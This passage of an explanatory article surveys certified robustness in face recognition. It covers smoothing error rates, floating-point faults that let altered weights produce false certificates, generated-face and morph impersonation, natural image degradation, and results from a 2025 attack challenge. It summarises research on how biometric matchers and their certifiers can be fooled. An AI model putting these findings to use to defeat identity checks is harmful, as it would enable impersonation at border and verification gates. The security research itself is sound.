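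Even if reconstruction were perfect, the certificate might not cover a real change of pose. When the traveller turns her head, the encoder receives a new photograph and returns a new code. The certificate covers the difference between the two codes only if that difference is a combination of the five attribute directions. Suppose the difference has length 0.5, with a component of 0.4 along the pose direction and none along the other four. The remaining perpendicular component has length 0.3 and lies outside the five directions. The certificate therefore doesn't cover the turn, although a pose change of 0.4 is within the budget. To see how often this happens, the operator could photograph volunteers at several angles and measure how much of the difference between their codes lies outside the five directions.

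Inversion may also work better for some people than for others. Pérez and colleagues presume that biased training data limits the diversity of the faces StyleGAN generates, and they warn that its images may contain artifacts.

### A million certified queries

Certified accuracy is measured on a test set, so it does not guarantee the result for a new traveller's photograph. Mangal and colleagues point out that "certified defence" can refer to a way of training a model, a test-set evaluation, or a check on each input as it arrives. Only the check on each input gives a guarantee for a particular traveller. A border gate that uses this check tries to certify each traveller's photograph, and if the certificate covers too small a range of perturbations, the gate abstains and sends the traveller to an officer.

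With smoothing at α = 0.001, the expected number of false certificates in a million certified queries is at most 1,000. A false certificate overstates the range of changes that would leave the model's answer the same, and it can lead to a wrong decision only if someone makes a change in the overstated part of that range.

The operator can reduce this risk by setting α to one in a million, which brings the expected number of false certificates down to at most one. If the model gives the same answer for 9,000 of 10,000 copies, this change lowers the radius at σ = 0.5 only from 0.61 to 0.60. But the operator can't rerun the procedure on one photograph and keep the largest radius, because every attempt adds another chance of error.

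In a gallery search, the operator has to renew earlier certificates after enrolling a new person. If the operator has stored the embeddings of the noisy copies, they can do this by comparing those embeddings with the new person's, without running the networks again. Storing 10,000 embeddings of 512 numbers each takes about 20 megabytes per photograph.

### When rounding breaks a proof

Proofs of robustness usually treat numbers as exact, but computers round them. The most common format for neural networks, float32, keeps about seven significant digits. Rounding can affect both the program that issues the certificates and the network itself.

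Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found faults in a published certifier for Lipschitz-based models. They took a network that classifies handwritten digits and repeatedly halved the weights in one layer while doubling those in the next. This barely changed the network's true Lipschitz constants, but a bug made the certifier compute far smaller ones. It then reported that 98.42% of 10,000 test images were correctly classified and robust to any change of length 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found successful attacks of that size on 8,682 of the certified images. In a related fault, rounding made the computed Lipschitz constant zero when weights were very small.

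Their replacement certifier calculates with exact fractions, and a program verifier has checked its code against a formal statement of robustness. But the network still rounds its calculations. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) looked for cases where this rounding makes the certifier's answers false.

For three ordinary float32 image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far too small to matter in practice. A search among 8-bit images found none at the standard radii of 0.141 to 0.3.

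After Murray altered the networks' weights, the certifier issued some false certificates. He added a million to every value in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and adjusted the output layer to cancel it. In exact arithmetic, this has almost no effect. In float32, 1,000,000.123456 becomes 1,000,000.125, so subtracting the million leaves 0.125 instead of 0.123456. The altered network was still 98.33% accurate, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of them, Murray found another image within that radius that the network classified differently. Similar alterations to classifiers for clothing and for small colour photographs produced 204 and 370 false certificates, or 2.5% and 7.9% of those issued. An operator who buys a face recognition model would run the same risk if the supplier could choose the weights.

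Rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so a larger Lipschitz constant can't account for rounding error. The ordinary check requires the leading score to exceed every other score by more than Lε, where L limits how fast the difference between the scores can change and ε is the radius. Murray's repaired check requires the lead to exceed Lε plus a bound on the rounding error at the photograph and at every input within ε of it.

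The repaired certifier rejected every certificate that Murray had shown to be false. It takes a few milliseconds per image on a laptop but certifies fewer images. On handwritten digits, the certified share fell only from 95.74% to 95.50%. On the colour photographs, it fell from 46.12% to 18.90%, or to 32.95% when measurements from a more precise run of the network tightened the bounds. With 16-bit numbers, the method certified nothing. Murray tested only small classifiers made of dense layers, so it is unknown how much the certified share would fall for a network like ArcFace.

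Rounding errors inside the network are less of a problem for smoothing, because its theorem holds for any function f, including one that rounds. But the theorem assumes exactly normal noise, which a computer can only approximate.

### Whether certificates make a system secure

Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". Their main objection is that a certificate can't show that a photograph is genuine. A certified answer can be wrong, and an altered photograph that already fools the gate can also receive a certificate. Cullen and colleagues consider the absence of a certificate the only reliable information an operator can act on.

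Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates can help attackers. Someone who can read the certified radius knows that no change inside it will work and can search beyond it. They therefore recommend restricting certificates to people with trusted access to the model. They also worry that an operator who hears the word "guarantee" may neglect other protections.

Two years earlier, Mangal and colleagues had argued that certificates end the cycle of new defences and stronger attacks, at least for the changes they cover. They mainly argue for certifying robustness to small pixel changes, which they call a minimal requirement for security-critical uses. They acknowledge that certified defences are not widely adopted, but deny that accuracy, robustness and efficient certification must conflict in theory. Their argument assumes that inputs with different correct answers are sufficiently far apart.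 This assumption is easier to accept for small pixel changes than for a combination of ageing and glasses that makes a traveller look like her sister.

The two positions are largely compatible. If the certified region around the received photograph includes the original, any alteration did not change the answer, although the operator can't tell from the certificate whether the photograph was altered. Cullen and colleagues accept that the answer stays constant when the attacker's limit is known and certified. Their objection matters most when the operator can't justify such a limit. It also applies to an impostor who presents her own unaltered face, because she has made no change for the certificate to rule out.

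Cullen and colleagues argue that incomplete protection may do harm if users mistake it for complete protection, in reply to the view that even incomplete protection is an improvement. At a passport gate, this would be a reason to keep the liveness check and the officer even if every match had a certificate.

### A test suite instead of a proof

Operators who lack the resources for formal analysis may prefer a fixed set of difficult test images. *A Test Suite for Efficient Robustness Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) introduces one called RobFace. An altered image that fools one model often fools others, and RobFace relies on this.

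To test glasses, for example, they started with 6,000 pairs of photographs and used one face recognition model to generate about 100 altered versions of each, with synthetic glasses covering at most 5% of the image. From these 600,000 cases, they used an optimisation procedure to choose 2,334 that would make several models' scores correlate as strongly as possible with their known robust accuracy under PGD. The correlation exceeded 90%.

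Zhang and Sun report that the suite also agrees with existing methods on models that were not used to choose the images, and that it is more than 200 times faster. The operator only has to run the system on the stored images and doesn't need access to its weights. This makes it practical to repeat the evaluation for every new version. A secret random seed can produce a different selection of images to stop developers from tuning a model to the published cases.

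The suite can substitute for formal analysis for comparing systems, but it can't replace a proof, because a system that passes all 2,334 cases may still fail on glasses it wasn't tested on. A high correlation shows only that the scores rise and fall together, and it would be the same if the suite overstated every system's robust accuracy by ten percentage points. Since PGD served as the reference, the suite also shares the weaknesses of an attack that can miss failures. But an operator can run the stored photographs through the detector and the alignment program as well as the model, which the certificates don't cover.

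### Product certification and legal conformity

A vendor may also call a face recognition product "certified" because a laboratory has tested it. In May 2024, the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets authentication standards, launched a certification programme for systems that compare a selfie with an identity document. According to ID Tech Wire's *FIDO Launches Certification Program for Face-based Remote IDV* (2024), the programme requires at least 10,000 tests covering different skin tones, ages and genders. Accredited laboratories measure how often the product rejects the right person, accepts the wrong one, or accepts a spoof such as a deepfake.

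Pérez and colleagues also used about 10,000 trials, all random alterations of one face, and a theorem extended the result to every alteration in a region around that face. FIDO's tests cover many people and the whole product, but no theorem extends their results to untested cases. Even if all 10,000 tests were independent impostor attempts and the product rejected every one, the result would show with 95% confidence only that its false acceptance rate is below about 0.03%.

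Legal conformity is also different from certified robustness. The European Union's AI Act treats biometric identification as a high-risk use, and Articles 9 to 15 set requirements for high-risk systems (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026, *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*). A system certified to a harmonised European standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements once the EU has published the standard in its Official Journal.

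| | Robustness certificate | FIDO certification | Conformity with the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it concerns | One model, one input and a stated set of changes | A vendor's product | A high-risk system and how its provider manages it |
| Evidence | A proof, sometimes combined with sampling | Laboratory tests | Technical results, documentation and procedures |
| What it establishes | The answer stays the same | Measured error and spoofing rates | The system meets legal requirements |

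Autischer and colleagues tested how close a developer can get to legal compliance without those standards. They improved a facial emotion recognition system until it met the reliability and fairness criteria in an assessment catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. They concluded that meeting the criteria was useful preparation but did not amount to compliance, partly because the harmonised standards were still incomplete.

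A robustness certificate could help a provider show compliance with Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider would still need separate evidence on risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency and human oversight.

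## Changes to a face that lie outside the certified set

A certificate for a photograph covers alterations to that photograph up to a stated size. An impostor can also present a face that isn't an altered version of any photograph. Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, tested face recognition models on newly generated faces that match a chosen person but look like somebody else. They included the 1-Lipschitz face model that several of them had built and Paik's group had certified, as well as four models trained on attacked photographs, a defence called adversarial training.

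### Generated faces against robust models

Each target was a person in an LFW photograph. An attempt succeeded if the model matched the generated face to the target and a separate program assigned the face to a gender or racial group that the target didn't belong to. For example, a face that the program classed as female had to match a man's photograph. Kim and colleagues set every model's threshold to give a false match rate of one in 1,000. For comparison, they ran an older attack that alters an existing photograph little by little.

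| Model | Genuine pairs accepted | Success of generated faces | Success of altered photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified 1-Lipschitz model | 84.0% | 76–91% | 25.5% |
| Adversarial training (PGD), ArcFace rule | 38.9% | 0% | 2.3% |
| Adversarial training (PGD), CosFace rule | 28.5% | 0% | 1.6% |
| Adversarial training (TRADES), ArcFace rule | 12.8% | 0% | 1.7% |
| Adversarial training (TRADES), CosFace rule | 51.9% | 0% | 3.7% |

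PGD and TRADES are adversarial training methods, and CosFace is a training rule similar to ArcFace's. The certified model's results range from 75.7% for faces classed as Black to 91.2% for faces classed as White.

The zeros are less impressive than they look because the adversarially trained models reject most people at this threshold, including genuine travellers. Even the most accepting of the four would turn away nearly half of genuine travellers. Kim and colleagues also tested each model at its most accurate threshold, using a version of the attack that received no information from the target model. The generated faces then succeeded in 4% to 83% of attempts against the adversarially trained models and 32% to 67% against the certified model. At these looser thresholds, the adversarially trained models also accept 7% to 17% of ordinary different-person pairs, so some of the generated faces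 may have matched by chance.

Kim and colleagues suspect that the certified model was vulnerable because its similarity scores resemble those of ordinary models. The certified model's threshold corresponds to an angle of about 77 degrees, compared with 23 to 61 degrees for the adversarially trained models. They also built a prototype that requires a closer match, which accepted 2.5% to 15.5% of the generated faces, while two ordinary models accepted at least 96.7%.

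Commercial systems were vulnerable too. When the targets were photographs of 500 celebrities, 92% to 99% of the generated faces succeeded against Amazon's face comparison service at its default threshold, and 9% to 41% succeeded at the stricter setting that Amazon recommends for law enforcement.

In the tests of robust models, the program that assigned generated faces to gender or racial groups classified 94% to 97% of labelled photographs correctly. For the commercial services, Kim and colleagues used the services' own classifiers, and in the prototype comparison they counted matches without checking the group. Even where they did check it, a difference in group is only a substitute for a human judgement that the two faces show different people.

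### Why the certificates still hold

Paik and colleagues guarantee the model's answer only for bounded changes to a given pair of photographs. The generated faces are too far from any given photograph for that guarantee to apply.

Suppose an impostor's own photograph has a certified non-match radius of 5 against the traveller's passport photo. A generated face that differs from his photograph by 0.2 in a typical pixel value is about 39 away, well outside that radius. Over that distance, the output of a 1-Lipschitz network can change by up to 39. If the output vector has length 10, a change that large could turn it in any direction, including towards the output for the passport photo.

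The false match rate does not protect against this either. A rate of one in 1,000 is measured on photographs of strangers from a test set, whereas an attacker picks a face because it matches. The resulting false match, like any other, can also receive a valid certificate.

The altered photographs differ in that they start from a given image. For the certified model, the successful ones were an average distance of 6.7 from the original. Kim and colleagues describe the sizes of the changes in this test, which averaged up to 9, as well above the usual limits for such attacks. If the certificates are correct, each successful change must have been larger than the certified radius of its pair.

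### Noise, blur and weather

Most of the difficult images a face recognition system receives involve no attacker. *OODFace* (Kang, Chen et al., 2024) tested 19 published models and three commercial services on simulations of 30 conditions that are rare in training data, each at five strengths. Twenty of the conditions degrade the image, through fog, blur, noise or objects in front of the face, and the other ten change the person's appearance.

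The table shows accuracy on the LFW pairs for some of the 20 image conditions, averaged over the five strengths. Guessing would score 50%. AdaFace, a newer model whose training rule adapts to image quality, had the best average.

| Condition | ArcFace | FaceNet | AdaFace | Lowest of 19 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 99.2% | 99.8% | 98.2% |
| Brightness | 99.1% | 98.2% | 99.7% | 95.7% |
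| Random occlusion | 94.6% | 93.7% | 98.4% | 86.1% |
| Defocus blur | 88.3% | 94.3% | 87.3% | 79.7% |
| Shot noise | 93.0% | 84.8% | 86.7% | 70.2% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 88.9% | 76.7% | 87.1% | 59.5% |

Noise does the most damage, especially salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white. ArcFace loses 11 points under defocus blur, one of three sensor faults tested, although Kang and colleagues describe the losses from sensor faults as negligible for most models. The other two, colour shift and pixelation, do little harm and raise the group's average.

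Accuracy on clean photographs doesn't predict these losses well. TopoFR, one of the newest models in the test, scores 99.8% on clean pairs and FaceNet scores 99.2%, but both average 92.5% over the 20 image conditions.

A pixel certificate would not cover even weak noise. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 moves ArcFace's crop by about 9.7, while smoothing with σ = 0.5 and 10,000 samples can certify a radius of at most 1.6. The smoothed model should still cope with this noise, because smoothing already adds noise with ten times the standard deviation. The noise falls outside the certificate because the certificate must hold for every change of a given size, including the worst one, and random noise is almost never the worst.

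The commercial services failed in another way, mainly by often reporting that they could find no face. All three were right on at least 98% of pairs of clean photographs, but over the 20 image conditions their accuracy averaged 64% for Aliyun, 70% for iFLYTEK and 79% for Tencent. Aliyun's service rejected every pair with salt-and-pepper noise. In the other 19 conditions, it was right on an average of 99.2% of the pairs it accepted. A certificate for the matcher would not have prevented most of these failures, since they happened before the matcher ran.

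Kang and colleagues then tested ten models with existing defences, which transform the input image or use adversarial training, and found only limited improvement. Programs that restore a damaged image before recognition helped against noise, particularly for the weaker models, but worsened results under some other conditions.

### Simulated changes of age, pose and expression

Changes in appearance reduced accuracy much less, by at most about 4% when Kang and colleagues averaged the results by category. They conclude that ageing is the hardest change for the models and accessories are the easiest.

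Kang and colleagues used one generative editing tool for eight of the ten changes: younger, older, mouth open, mouth closed, eyes open, eyes closed, and a turn to either side. AdaFace loses between 3.0 and 3.4 percentage points on each of these, so opening the mouth is about as harmful as growing older. It loses 0.5 points on a fringe with glasses and 0.1 on makeup, which were both made by other methods. The eight losses are so similar that they may come mostly from the editing tool, which has to rebuild the face before it can change anything, rather than from the changes themselves. Kang and colleagues consider their simulations close to real effects, but running the same faces through the tool without any edit would show how much of the loss it causes.

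The order of severity is different in real photographs. Deng and colleagues found that large pose differences lowered ArcFace's accuracy more than large age gaps did, whereas the simulated head turns were among the mildest of the eight edits.

These results can't be placed inside or outside the budgets of Pérez and colleagues, because the two groups measured change in different units. Another difference is that Kang's group measured the average effect of a typical pair of glasses, while an attack on the eyeglasses direction looks for the version that does the most harm.

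### Blurred faces and surveillance video

The amount of blur poorly predicts whether a model will recognise someone. *TransFIRA+* (Tu, Narayan and colleagues, 2026) reports that some blurred faces remain recognisable while some sharp ones are not, and that the same image can be easy for one model and ambiguous for another. A blur limit certified for one face and model may therefore be of little use in predicting the limit for another face or model.

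Tu and colleagues measure recognisability from a model's embeddings, using a similarity and a margin. The similarity is the cosine similarity between a photograph's embedding and the average embedding of the right person. The margin is that similarity minus the photograph's similarity to the nearest wrong person's average. If the margin is above zero, the nearest average belongs to the right person. A photograph with similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 has a margin of 0.1, and so does one with 0.3 and 0.2. Tu and colleagues train a second network to predict both the similarity and the margin from the image alone, because the right person's identity is unknown when the system is in use.

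The test used BRIAR, a benchmark of long-range surveillance footage. The system combined many images of a person into one embedding, and the threshold allowed one false match in a million. With a plain average, an ArcFace model trained on web photographs matched 8.5% of genuine pairs. When the system discarded images with a predicted margin below zero and gave more weight to those with a high predicted similarity, the same model matched 59.8%.

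Accuracy depends just as much on the training photographs. At the same false match rate and with plain averaging, this ArcFace model matched 78.8% of genuine pairs on the IJB-C benchmark. A CosFace model trained on BRIAR had the opposite pattern, matching 75.0% on BRIAR and 24.4% on IJB-C. A model moved from a passport gate to a distant camera can therefore lose most of its accuracy without any attack, even though every certificate issued at the gate remains valid.

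### Accessories, masks and morphs

In 2016, Sharif and colleagues showed that someone can deliberately fool face recognition models by wearing glasses with patterns printed on the frames. A latent certificate for StyleGAN's eyeglasses direction doesn't cover an unusual printed pattern, and a pixel certificate's radius is too small to cover it. Frames that cover 5% of ArcFace's crop and change each value there by 0.5 move the image by an L2 distance of about 22.

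Full face masks are another kind of disguise. Kang and colleagues made five masks from different materials and found that the effect of poor imaging conditions depended on the material and didn't follow the pattern for real faces. They suggest that a system could use this difference to detect masks.

A morph, a blend of two people's faces, is most dangerous as the photograph on file. Suppose the embeddings of a traveller and an accomplice are 80 degrees apart, and the morph in the passport lies halfway between them, 40 degrees from each. With a threshold of 60 degrees, both people match it. If the network is 1-Lipschitz and its outputs have length 10, both matches have a certified radius of 10 × sin 20° ≈ 3.4. The certificates are correct because they take the photograph on file as given and cover only changes to the photograph at the gate.

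### The 2025 adversarial attack challenge

Researchers have tried to build shared tests for such threats. FaceSec (2021) sorted attacks on face recognition by what the attacker knows, whether the change is digital or physical, and which defence the system uses. Later tests include OODFace for natural conditions, the RobFace suite of stored images, and a public competition at the 2025 International Joint Conference on Biometrics.

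*Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition whose organisers generated attacks against a public ArcFace model, then used the altered images on models they had not seen. The hidden test set had 11,000 genuine pairs and 100,000 different-person pairs of good-quality images similar to visa photographs. The organisers made 44,000 attempts at evasion, which means breaking a genuine match, and 220,000 at impersonation. Three of the four attack methods were new to the teams.

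The table gives the attack success rates for the winning entry and for all four entries:

| Attack | Winner | All four entries |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted pixel values, evasion | 82% | 82–100% |
| Grid of black lines, evasion | 71% | 54–73% |
| Gradient attack in small patches, evasion | 41% | 28–41% |
| Gradient attack at several scales, evasion | 14% | 14–41% |
| Gradient attack in small patches, impersonation | 20% | 14–47% |
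| Gradient attack at several scales, impersonation | 6% | 6–47% |

The winning model was a FaceNet trained on CASIA-WebFace that blurred every image slightly before recognising it. Blurring removes much of the fine pattern that a gradient attack adds, but it can't remove a grid of black lines. The two crude changes, which need no knowledge of any model, did the most damage.

The adversarially trained entry came last, but this is weak evidence against adversarial training because the entry's equal error rate was 39.2% even on unaltered images, compared with 4.1% for the winner. The gradient evasion attacks raised its error rate only to 39.7–39.8%, so the training may have worked against those attacks even though the model was poor.

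Tremoço and colleagues conclude that breaking a match is easier than impersonating somebody. They used two attacks for both purposes, and those results support the conclusion in three of the four entries. In the fourth, the adversarially trained model was slightly easier to fool by impersonation.

In a separate track, teams tried to detect altered images. The best detector missed 0.2% of them and wrongly flagged 3.5% of clean images. Such a detector could refuse inputs that no certificate covers, but its own performance is not certified. Another team's detector did well overall but much worse on the grid, where it scored 0.77 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

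### Sorting the failures by cause

A certificate can miss a change because the change moves in a direction the certificate doesn't include, because it is too large, or because the input is not an altered version of the certified photograph at all. The cause depends on the type of certificate:

| Change | Latent certificate for five attributes | Pixel-distance certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, defocus blur or fog | Outside the attribute directions | Beyond the budget |
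| Printed spectacle frames or a grid of lines | Outside the attribute directions | Beyond the budget |
| Large change of age or pose | Beyond the budget, and often partly outside the directions | Beyond the budget |
| Generated face that matches a stranger | Different kind of input | Different kind of input |
| Morph as the photograph on file | Different kind of input | Different kind of input |

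The remedy depends on why a change lies outside the certified set. An analyst can add directions to a latent certificate, for example by combining it with a formula for blur, though every new direction makes a large region harder to certify. A more robust model or a tighter proof can extend the perturbation budget. Neither remedy helps against a generated face or a morph. An operator has to counter those with a stricter threshold, a liveness check at the gate, or control over how photographs get into passports.

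### Whether the certified radius predicts real errors

No published study appears to have compared a face recognition model's certified radii with its error rates in use. NIST runs large evaluations of face recognition under realistic conditions, including attempts to deceive a system with a fake face. But as Tremoço and colleagues note, these evaluations don't explicitly address adversarial attacks, so they don't provide a direct comparison either.

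Of the five robust models in Kim's tests, the certified model was the most accurate at a fixed false match rate but also the most vulnerable to generated faces. In Kang's tests, defences against small pixel changes gave little protection against natural changes. This evidence is indirect because neither group reported a certified radius for each photograph, so a photograph's radius could still be related to its chance of failing.

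A study of whether the certified radius predicts rejections outside the certified set would need several real photographs of each person. The analyst would certify one genuine pair per person, then count how often the system rejects that person's other photographs, taken on other days or with the head turned. If the radius is predictive, the system should reject people with larger radii less often.

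The analyst would also have to compare the radius with the plain similarity score, which needs no certificate. For a 1-Lipschitz model, the radius of a match is r sin(τ − θ). For a given length r, a smaller angle θ therefore means a larger radius, as long as τ − θ is at most 90 degrees. The radius adds only r to the information in the similarity score, so a correlation between radius and errors might show only that close matches are more reliable than matches that barely pass the threshold.

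This length might be useful, because a model called MagFace is trained to make it reflect image quality. Tu and colleagues tried MagFace's quality scores as weights for the images in BRIAR. For the ArcFace model trained on web photographs, the scores raised the share of genuine pairs matched only from 8.5% to 9.2%, while their own predictions achieved 59.8%. MagFace has no Lipschitz constraint, so the length might be more informative in a certified model, but nobody seems to have tested this.
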